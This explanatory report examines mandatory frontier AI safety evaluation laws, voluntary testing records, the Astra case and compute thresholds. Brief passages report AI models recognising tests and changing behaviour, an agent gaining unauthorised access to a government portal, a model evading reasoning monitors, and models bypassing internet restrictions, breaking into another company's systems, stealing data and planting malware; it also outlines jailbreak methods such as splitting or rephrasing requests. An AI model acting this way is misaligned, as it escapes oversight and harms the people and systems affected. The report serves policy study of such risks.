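# Mandatory AI safety evaluations: what would give them teeth, what the bare minimum is, and how to stop them becoming box-ticking

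## What mandatory testing is, and what would give it teeth

Mandatory AI safety evaluation is testing that the law imposes on companies building the most capable AI models. It looks for severe dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack that no person directed, or a model that its developer can no longer control. Until recently, nearly all such testing was voluntary. The European Union and California now have laws in force that relate to it, and in 2026 members of the US Congress and the Australian government proposed more.

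Specialists call these systems frontier models. Each is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust while the model trains on text, images and code. Nobody programs its abilities line by line, so the developer (the company that trains it) finds out what it can do largely by trying it. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers usually set the boundary by the amount of computation used in training. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets it at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The bill also sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident to which the model materially contributed.

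### What an evaluation measures

Some evaluations measure dangerous capabilities. Testers give the model a task, such as breaking into a practice network or planning the steps of a laboratory procedure, and measure how far it gets. It is often useful to compare the result with what someone could do using a search engine, because a model that only repeats what the search would have found adds little danger. The score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out everything the model can do, so a strong model tested carelessly can score the same as a weak one tested thoroughly.

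Other evaluations measure safeguards. The testers assume the model has the dangerous ability and act as attackers. They rephrase a forbidden request, split it into harmless-looking pieces, or pose as someone authorised to make it, and they record how long the model's refusals and filters hold.

A model's own conduct is a separate thing to test. Developers increasingly release models as agents, which act through software tools over many steps and can do harm that nobody requested. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that this incident prompted Australia's plans for a law. Conduct is probably the hardest of these things to test, because a model may recognise the test and change its behaviour. Research from the developers OpenAI and Anthropic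 and the testing group Apollo Research has found models doing this, according to *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026). Even when models don't do this, evaluations often fail to measure what their designers want them to, a problem that CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats as unsolved.

Checking the developer is separate from testing the model, and can mean either a compliance audit or an adequacy assessment. Large developers publish safety frameworks, which are their own rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what its framework promised, while an adequacy assessment judges whether the promises and the safeguards are good enough. Suppose a framework promises twenty questions on virology before each release. An auditor who finds all twenty questions and their answers on file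 has to report compliance, but an assessor can conclude that twenty questions would never have revealed the danger. The FRONTIER Act provides for an annual audit of large developers and, for the very largest, an ongoing adequacy assessment by an independent verification organization, a private evaluator with a government licence.

### Four links

To work, a mandate needs a duty to test, a standard fixed in advance, a competent and independent judge, and a consequence that depends on the verdict. A hypothetical case shows why.

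A developer called Tarn has finished a model, Tarn-4, and plans to release it on 1 March. Nobody at Tarn knows it yet, but the model can talk a biology student through the hard parts of growing a dangerous virus. Under a complete mandate, Tarn must submit the model for testing. A rule published a year earlier bars the sale of any model that more than doubles what novices can achieve, unless it has stronger safeguards. A laboratory with no stake in Tarn compares two groups of students on a twenty-step procedure. Students with a search engine complete four steps, and students with Tarn-4 complete thirteen. Tarn-4 fails, and Tarn can't release it until it has better safeguards and the laboratory has tried to break them.

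Without a duty to submit models for testing, Tarn, which is behind schedule, sends none, and the laboratory has nothing to test against the standard. Federal policy in the United States is close to this. Developers may submit a model for a 30-day review before release, and the executive order behind the scheme expressly rules out mandatory licensing, as Mills notes.

Without the standard, the laboratory still reports thirteen steps against four, but Tarn's lawyers can argue that seven steps remain and that those seven need equipment no student owns. Officials can then approve or block the release on the same figures, depending on whether they want it or distrust Tarn. So a missing standard can hurt developers too. In June 2026 the Trump administration in effect curbed Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models and requested that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6, though no statute defined a pass.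 The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls this a de facto licensing scheme in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, and wants rules in its place so that consequences do not depend on politics.

Now suppose the judge is the weak part. Tarn hires a firm that earns most of its income from Tarn, and allows it four days for the test. The firm asks the model fifty textbook questions, the model declines to answer the worst of them, and the firm concludes that the model gives novices no meaningful help. Nobody has lied, and a firm with no ties to Tarn but no biologists on its staff might well have reached the same result. The judge therefore needs to be both competent and independent.

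In the last case, everything is in place except a consequence for failing. The laboratory tests the model properly and reports a clear failure. Tarn files a written response and releases the model on 1 March.

In all four versions, Tarn-4 can be released on the planned day with the planned safeguards, though in the version without a standard this depends on which official decides. The last version slightly understates the effect of laws that rely on disclosure, since a published failure can influence customers, insurers or the next legislature. California's SB 53 rests on roughly that reasoning. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents it as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. That evidence is useful, but any change then depends on someone else's later decision, when the model is already on sale.

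### Three questions about teeth

"Teeth" here means legal consequences that change what a developer does. Looking separately at what happens to developers that don't test, misreport a test, or fail one is more informative than looking at the largest fine in the statute, because that fine may apply to an offence no one is likely to commit.

The consequences of failing, refusing the test and filing a false report have to fit together. If failing would delay Tarn-4 by two months at a cost of $200 million, and refusing the test brings a fine of $10 million, Tarn will refuse. If refusing would ruin Tarn but a false report carries a small penalty and is hard to detect, Tarn has a reason to slant the report. Making only the penalty for failure severe makes refusing and misreporting more attractive.

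Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a very large developer that retains no licensed evaluator faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day the violation lasts. The same penalty covers a material misrepresentation in the developer's formal reply to an assessment. If a developer takes the test honestly and does badly, the bill provides for recommended corrections, a written response and a further opinion from the evaluator, but lists no penalty for the bad verdict itself. The matter must go to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model, only if the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore receive a bad verdict on a very dangerous model without triggering that referral.

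ARI claims that no existing law or current proposal requires developers to have safety practices that adequately address the risks. This is true of at least the FRONTIER Act, even though the bill centres on an adequacy assessment. Developers must undergo the assessment, but the bill's penalties don't make it an offence to do badly in it. It is an offence, however, for a developer to break its own safety framework. A developer that promises little and keeps its word is therefore in a safer legal position than one that promises a lot and falls short, unless the regulator uses its power to set minimum contents for frameworks.

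European law sets a larger maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models, at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It is less clear how the fine applies to a poor test result. Mills reports that the EU has not specified which testing methods would satisfy the duty, and without a settled method it is hard to tell whether the model failed or the test was badly designed.

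### Two meanings of "bare minimum"

The "bare minimum" in AI testing can mean two things. It can mean the fewest conditions a law must meet for its testing mandate to have any effect, and the four links are an attempt to list them. It can also mean the minimum standard a developer must reach to comply.

A law can satisfy the first and still set a useless minimum standard. If the rule for Tarn-4 were that novices must complete all twenty steps before the model counts as dangerous, every link would be present, but almost no model would fail. Even a sensible minimum can become the most a developer does. If Tarn's engineers used to run two hundred tests and the law requires thirty, managers will question whether to keep funding the other hundred and seventy.

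In American debates, "floor" can also mean a federal law that leaves states free to be stricter, whereas a "ceiling" prevents states from going further. The choice between them is about which government may legislate, and it need not make any test better.

Campaigners have mostly used "minimum" in the first sense. On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations, including the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, and five individuals wrote to the Senate leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer. They asked for binding, government-set safety standards, mandatory and independent evaluations, and a federal floor that preserves states' power to go further. The letter, on the website of ARI (2026), one of the signatories, calls these safeguards the "minimum threshold" for a federal framework.

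Of the four links, the letter is strong on the duty and the judge's independence. The signatories say who should write the standard but not what it should contain. They ask only that standards be "enforceable", without specifying the consequence of failing, so a law that imposed heavy penalties for skipping a test and none for failing one could arguably meet their terms.

ARI's own list of six conditions closes much of that gap. Models would have to pass their evaluations, and developers whose models showed dangerous capabilities would have to put adequate safeguards in place. Federal agencies would penalise developers that failed to evaluate and address the risks, and there would be a defined procedure for pausing or prohibiting deployment in the worst cases. There is not yet a private market of independent assessors, a problem the letter does not address, so ARI would have the government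 provide the assurance first and hand the work over to private assessors gradually, if at all.

The letter goes further than ARI's condition on testing in one respect. Its signatories want more examination of models before deployment "both internally and externally", which most naturally includes a developer's use of a model inside the company. ARI's condition applies before a model "reaches the public", so a developer could comply while its own staff and software used a model for months that no outsider had examined.

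The two documents also differ on state law. ARI would let a strong federal statute displace state rules within a narrow area, while the letter's signatories want states to keep the right to add requirements. The issue is part of the bare minimum because Congress may offer a federal mandate in exchange for weaker state laws, and the signatories fear a bad trade. Testing does not logically require either position, since Tarn-4 would get the same result on the same test under both.

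### Where compulsory testing stands

News coverage tends not to distinguish announcements from laws. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that AI companies in Australia would have to follow new "mandatory" safeguards, and The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that these would include independent checks of frontier models. Parliament has not yet passed the safeguards into law. ACS's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that a bill is expected in early 2027, while EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) says the government has set no date. The size of the penalties is also undecided.

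| Regime | Status in December 2026 | What it means for testing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025 | Developers must evaluate models that pose systemic risk; the EU AI Office can run its own evaluations |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | A framework similar to California's |
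| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; lawmakers passed it in May 2026 | A framework similar to California's |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Proposed; in committee in the House | Annual compliance audits, plus adequacy assessments for the largest developers |
| Massachusetts Senate provision | Proposed; not state law | Would create a duty at state level |
| Australia's AI standards law | Proposed; no bill in parliament yet | Independent evaluation of frontier models |
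| United Kingdom | No statute compels testing | The government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers |

The line for the FRONTIER Act is the most likely to change. As introduced on 23 July 2026, the bill would stop states from imposing their own new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the bill's targets. On 19 November Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, released a new summary under which more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full revised text had not appeared by the end of November, and the bill will have to be reintroduced if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January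 2027.

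## What voluntary testing has achieved, and whether to compel it

Outside testers have been publishing results on frontier models since 2023, mostly without any law requiring developers to act on them. If developers fix what the testers find anyway, a legal duty would add cost and delay for little gain. If they don't, real models are being handled like Tarn-4 in the last of the four cases, where a clear bad result did not change the release date.

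### What developers did with the findings

Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to measure this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. They gathered 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and drew 1,120 distinct findings from them. They then picked out the 211 findings that were adverse, came from empirical work, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

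The researchers identified 179 findings that met criteria for significant risk they had set beforehand. For each, they looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly tied it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some form, but binding action followed in only one case.

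The definition is strict and the team had only public documents to work from, so a developer that reads a report and quietly retrains its model without crediting anyone counts the same as one that ignored the report. So does a developer that fixed the flaw before publication because the testers had warned it. Casper and colleagues therefore conclude that there is "limited public evidence" that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can trace and verify.

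Unannounced fixes could raise the 14% figure considerably. If developers had fixed the problem in half of the 154 silent cases, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. But nobody outside the companies could tell which 77 findings were still open, and a hospital or bank choosing a model would want to know.

The count can also make developers look more responsive than they are. A documented fix may not work, or the company may have planned it before the outside testing began. The sample also leaves out anything testers found but never published. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), outside evaluators usually get access because a frontier company invites or pays them. Either way, the company controls the terms, which can include limits on what they report. The Belfer Center figures are therefore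 strong evidence that voluntary testing leaves little public record, but weaker evidence that developers ignore the results.

### The American arrangement

The US government evaluates AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. CAISI works under voluntary agreements with developers. In early May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI (Hatheway 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*).

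Most of the best-known American developers take part in voluntary testing, but CAISI's budget is only $15 million. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) considers this too small for systematic assessment and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. The centre has also lacked stable leadership. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST became acting director, as Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.

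The executive order behind the pre-release reviews, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dates from 2 June 2026. A writer in The American Bazaar describes it as "requiring" companies to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release, while Sexton, citing the order, describes submission as voluntary and warns that developers can walk away at any time. Sexton's reading fits better with the order's rejection of mandatory licensing, though a government could in principle demand access without issuing licences. "Up to" also makes 30 days the maximum, so a developer that hands over its model three days before launch would still fit the American Bazaar description.

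### A model rated "Critical"

OpenAI's handling of its Astra models in 2026 is some of the better evidence for the voluntary system. The company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, ranks models' hacking ability, with "Critical" above "High". A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

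On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. It paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and promised to let government agencies and some safety organisations test it. On 1 September it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), citing among other evidence a test in which Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

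The rating did not prevent the release, and the framework didn't require it to. As OpenAI describes the rule, a Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development and before release, against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are strong enough. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it worked on them, and it initially limited advanced hacking uses to a small group of testers. In one set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also volunteered in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade the systems that monitor its reasoning when testers instructed it to try.

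Outside evidence was mixed at first. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, found that the model consistently exploited serious flaws across a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. That result alone would not have shown that either of OpenAI's conditions was met, so OpenAI rated its own model more severely than Irregular's evidence required.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published firmer evidence on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra broke into it in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI thinks the results support the Critical rating for both Astra models, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s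 hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The results bear mostly on the second of OpenAI's conditions, since Zero Energy is one simulated network and the first condition concerns many real systems. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The results are therefore much stronger evidence of what the models can do than of what a member of the public could do with them.

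Both models were on sale before anyone outside could read this. GPT-6 Astra had been out for almost three months. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before launch, between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI released it about a week later with the Critical rating already attached. The December report was followed by advice to everyone else, with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

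OpenAI deserves some credit for this. No statute required it to announce the danger in August, slow down, or give a foreign government a model with its safeguards off. But the company and AISI agreed on the rating, so the voluntary arrangement has not been tried in the harder situation where AISI judges a model Critical and its developer insists that it is only High. The case also shows a limit of the Belfer method. OpenAI added its safeguards before AISI reported, so under the study's definition a coder would probably record no specific response to AISI's finding, even though the company had plainly responded to the danger.

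### Why goodwill may not last

The main argument for compulsion is that competition can lead developers to break their promises even if they aren't reckless. Suppose that $150 million of the $200 million a failed test would cost Tarn is business lost to Corvane, a rival that releases on time. Tarn's managers may sincerely want to wait and still conclude that they can't afford to. A law that holds Corvane to the same test would take away most of its head start, and Tarn's cost of waiting would fall towards $50 million. On this view, a promise that held last year may not hold when a competitor is a month ahead.

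Some evidence suggests that promises do weaken. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported an outside review's finding that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Competition is a plausible cause, though a company can also drop a rule because it has proved useless. Astra's delay is evidence on the other side, since OpenAI accepted it despite having strong rivals. Still, the release came only 27 days after the first warning, and OpenAI alone decided when to end the delay.

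A voluntary system also depends on developers noticing and disclosing their own failures. A commentary in Fortune (2026) cites two incidents that nobody detected at the time, one in which models stole data and another in which they planted malware. The companies disclosed both later, but nothing guarantees they will disclose the next one. Invited testers may also miss it. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), third parties have mostly tested models from outside the company and before release, which gives them little view of what happens inside. During OpenAI's internal testing, for example, models bypassed restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

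Sexton and ARI also argue for a statute on the grounds that the United States already compels AI companies, but without rules. The June curbs on Anthropic began on the 12th, ten days after the executive order, with an export-control directive that in effect suspended access to Fable 5 worldwide. According to Sexton, the government acted without a systematic evaluation, after another company found a way round the model's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier testing. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. This is a better argument than Sexton's comparison with cars and medicines, because it doesn't assume that AI tests are as reliable as crash tests.

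Opponents can reply that a statute wouldn't necessarily end such interventions. Export-control powers would survive unless Congress also narrowed them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, would still decide whether to suspend a model, and Sexton accepts that this leaves enforcement open to political influence. A mandate would make arbitrary decisions easier to challenge only if officials had to justify them against a test result.

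### What compulsion could cost

On 6 December the UK business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing in a BBC interview. He argued that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and that a British law passed alone could restrict the country's access to models from abroad, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear, Corbett (2026) reports in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Reynolds spoke after a week of warnings from MI6 and the prime minister, Constantin (2026) notes in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Less than three weeks earlier, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had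 included access to models, safety evidence before release and a power to stop among the gaps in Britain's approach.

The objection is serious for a country of Britain's size, because a developer that dislikes the terms can launch elsewhere first. Losing access might also hurt most in cybersecurity, the field AISI had just tested, because defenders use these models to find holes in their networks before attackers do.

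But Reynolds's argument is mainly about which country should legislate. It is much weaker against an American law, since developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give up their home market to avoid it. It is also weaker against the European Union, which is a far larger market than Britain and already imposes evaluation duties. Britain could also accept a test that developers already have to take elsewhere, which would give them little reason to stay away. Reynolds's best answer is probably that AISI got a pre-release model with the safeguards off by asking, while a legal demand might have brought in lawyers and led to narrower access. It is hard to know whether developers would stay so helpful if AISI's results began to cost them money.

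The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026), published a month before the executive order, makes a more positive case for keeping testing voluntary. It proposes that developers could choose to share with CAISI any models that have materially new abilities. The federal cybersecurity agency could then fund help for state and local governments, companies and others to prepare. The test would serve as an early warning, and nobody would have to decide whether the model may go on sale. The plan needs no new legal powers, and developers would have a reason to join, because they would avoid a public backlash and perhaps heavier regulation. The British advice after the Zero Energy result was roughly this kind of response, but it came after launch.

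Supporters of compulsion reply that the developer with the most to hide can decline testing, or can take part and then release its model on schedule regardless of what CAISI finds. The proposal also relies on the threat of compulsion more than it appears to, because fear of heavier regulation can only persuade developers to volunteer if they think such regulation might come.

There are also doubts about the tests themselves. A writer in The American Bazaar doubts that anyone can assess a frontier model comprehensively in 30 days, because many weaknesses emerge only after thousands or millions of real uses. Regulators could both miss real dangers and raise false alarms. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the science and about evaluators' independence. For example, a law barring any model able to defeat hardened targets would have allowed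 GPT-6 Astra on the basis of Irregular's test and barred it on the basis of AISI's. The two tests used different targets, and "hardened" has no single agreed meaning, so legislators would have had to choose a definition before they knew how much depended on it.

Advocates of mandatory audits answer that aviation and medicine had no mature safety science when regulation began, and that the duty to demonstrate safety helped to produce it. They have a point, but regulators in both fields also learned a great deal from crashes and poisonings, and a law against catastrophic risk is meant to prevent such disasters. Funding would also have to come first. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its Zero Energy test, and GPT-6.2 Astra then beat it at a median cost of $168 a run. An agency with CAISI's budget would struggle to keep replacing tests at that rate.

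The Belfer study suggests a more modest form of compulsion. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and they recommend formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. Much of this can begin before anyone agrees on a pass mark. An imperfect test is a poor basis for automatically banning a model, but it is good enough to justify requiring the developer to respond publicly to the finding by a fixed date. That requirement would have revealed what became of the 154 findings. It would not block a release by itself, and whether regulators should have that power is a separate decision. On present evidence, the case for compelling access and answers is therefore stronger than the case for compelling a pass.

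Even a modest duty would burden new companies more than established ones. If preparing for an evaluation and responding to it costs $5 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, while one with $50 million spends 10%. Evaluations could also delay releases. Sexton, who favours compulsion, points out that frontier models ship within months, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, and a start-up is less able than Google to go without income while it waits. Large developers might even welcome a rule that their challengers can't afford. The usual remedy is to apply the law only to the biggest developers, which works as long as smaller ones can't build equally dangerous models.

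## Choosing which developers and models are tested, and when

Legislators have to decide which models must be tested before anyone knows which ones are dangerous, so they rely on things they can check beforehand, mainly the computing power used to train a model and the size of the company behind it. Both are indirect measures of danger. A rule based on company size could exempt a small developer's model that helps people grow viruses, while most of the models it covered would not help anyone do that.

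### Computing power, revenue and spending

The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives uses both. Its lightest duties apply to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer enters a higher tier, with heavier duties, only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test.

| FRONTIER Act tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
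|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | A public report with each new or substantially modified model; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; regular summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | An ongoing adequacy assessment by a licensed evaluator |

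Affiliates count towards the totals, so a company can't leave a tier by splitting itself up.

The revenue test is odd because it exempts companies that spend heavily on AI but earn little. Suppose Tarn has earned $4 billion in three years and spent $12 billion on AI. It spends enough for the top tier but earns too little, so no licensed evaluator would have to judge whether its safeguards for Tarn-4 are adequate. A laboratory with rich investors and no product would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. A company that can spend $10 billion on AI can afford an assessment, so it doesn't need a test that presumably exists to spare companies that can't.

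California's SB 53 uses the same compute threshold with a simpler financial test. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives the same revenue figure for Illinois, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions in the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the only one of the three states that also requires a yearly independent audit.

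The European compute threshold is ten times lower and has no financial test. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

### Working out whether a law covers a model

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of data it trained on can estimate its training compute:

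training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments and other small pieces of data it trains on. The formula multiplies by six because training takes roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how the weights should change. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so the formula uses the number of active parameters rather than the total.

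Training a model with one trillion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. The model would cross the American threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens and the European one at about 1.7 trillion.

A developer that wanted to stay under the threshold could stop the first training run at 15 trillion tokens and improve the model afterwards. It could use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. If the developer trains the model on 2 trillion tokens of these attempts, the formula adds 1.2 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.02 × 10^26. Generating the attempts takes further computation. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning,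 so this model is over the threshold. If they counted only the first run, a developer could move much of its training into the second stage and avoid being covered, with an equally capable model.

Later training is harder to deal with when a different company does it. The FRONTIER Act's definition adds the compute used by the new developer to the compute used for the original model. Read literally, the definition makes a start-up a frontier developer if it slightly adjusts a downloadable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, though the start-up would probably face only the lightest duties.

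The EU exempts nearly all such companies. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or 3 × 10^25 for the 9 × 10^25 model. A company that can't find out the original figure may use a third of 10^25 instead if the model poses systemic risk, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuned models, according to a California State Assembly document.

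*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, so few people who modify a model will come near a third. But *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards built into a model. The one-third rule is therefore unlikely to catch one of the riskiest changes anyone can make.

### Which way the line should move

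Compute has practical advantages. A developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before starting it, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute relatively easy to measure. But the danger a given amount of compute can produce keeps changing.

Developers learn over time to build more capable models with the same amount of compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, and that training a model that can give a novice real help with a virus takes 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026. It would take 10^26 in 2027 and 5 × 10^25 in 2028, and the American laws would no longer apply. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which costs much less than building the same ability from scratch.

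A model can also gain abilities from computation used after training, by making many attempts at a problem or reasoning about it for longer. Ansari suggests that an ability needing 10^26 training operations in a single pass might need only 10^24 if the developer makes up the difference with this later computation. These figures are illustrative, not measured. None of the thresholds Ansari surveyed counts computation used after training.

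A compute threshold can leave out models that a regulator might want to examine. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were below SB 53's threshold in 2025. CAISI had found those models far easier to hijack or trick into breaking their rules than comparable American models, which shows that compute is a poor guide to safeguards. Weak safeguards matter only if a model has a dangerous ability, however, so the finding doesn't show that DeepSeek's models could have contributed to a catastrophe.

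A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), as of July 2024 developers had officially reported only one model available in the EU above 10^25 FLOP, though outsiders estimated that a few others had crossed that threshold. Crowell & Moring cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the higher US threshold by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will be ordinary by 2030 standards, but evaluators will still have to spend time on each.

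Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run the scheme, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The official must aim for the level that covers models presenting catastrophic risk and excludes others, allowing for more efficient algorithms and hardware. But if a review in 2028 found that the right compute threshold was 3 × 10^25, the Under Secretary could not adopt it. The Secretary of Commerce's emergency power to suspend models would not cover a dangerous model at 5 × 10^25 either, because it applies only to frontier models.

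There are decent reasons for such a limit. A start-up can plan around a threshold that won't drop after it has raised money, and an agency can't extend the rules to hundreds more companies without going back to Congress. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the rulemaking power as "narrow", which suggests that the sponsors want the limit. There is also concern about setting the threshold too low. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued on 30 November that a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would burden small developers and help rich ones, since leading models now use about 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The proposed threshold comes from a draft bill by Anthropic, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports.

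But the financial tests can protect small companies without the compute threshold. If the FRONTIER Act's threshold fell to 10^25 operations for developers that already spend $1 billion, it would cover their models trained with less compute without covering any start-ups. Congress could also allow the threshold to be lowered with long notice. The bill already delays any change by at least 180 days, which would be more useful to developers if the threshold could go down.

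The underlying disagreement is about the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to track the most advanced models should rise as those models grow, but one meant to catch any model that could help kill more than 50 people should fall as such models become cheaper to make, because a virus doesn't become less lethal when better models appear. Defences do improve, particularly in cybersecurity, where an old attack stops working once people patch their systems, so the case for lowering the threshold is stronger for biology than for hacking. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophe in absolute terms, by deaths and damage, yet its thresholds can only rise, which suits the aim of tracking the most advanced models.

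In the EU, a model's capabilities can override the compute threshold. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it isn't that capable, and the Commission must adjust the threshold when the technology requires it. This is more flexible than the American approach, but it works only if someone notices the capable model. Because the standard is a match with the most advanced models, it could also miss a low-compute model that is mediocre at most things but excellent at virology.

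If the law covered models based on capability alone, a developer would have to test its model to learn whether the law required a test. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* instead treats training compute as a first filter before closer scrutiny. A legislator could, for example, require a short set of automated tests for every model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and a full evaluation for those above 10^26 or with worrying scores. A small developer would then pay only for a few days of screening, unless its model's scores triggered the full evaluation.

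### When to test

Testing during training gives the earliest warning, while the developer can still change course easily. But an unfinished model may lack abilities that later reinforcement learning will give it, so a good result is only provisional. The EU gets early notice without requiring a test during training. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU's threshold, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that this can happen while they are still planning the training run. That could give a regulator months to prepare.

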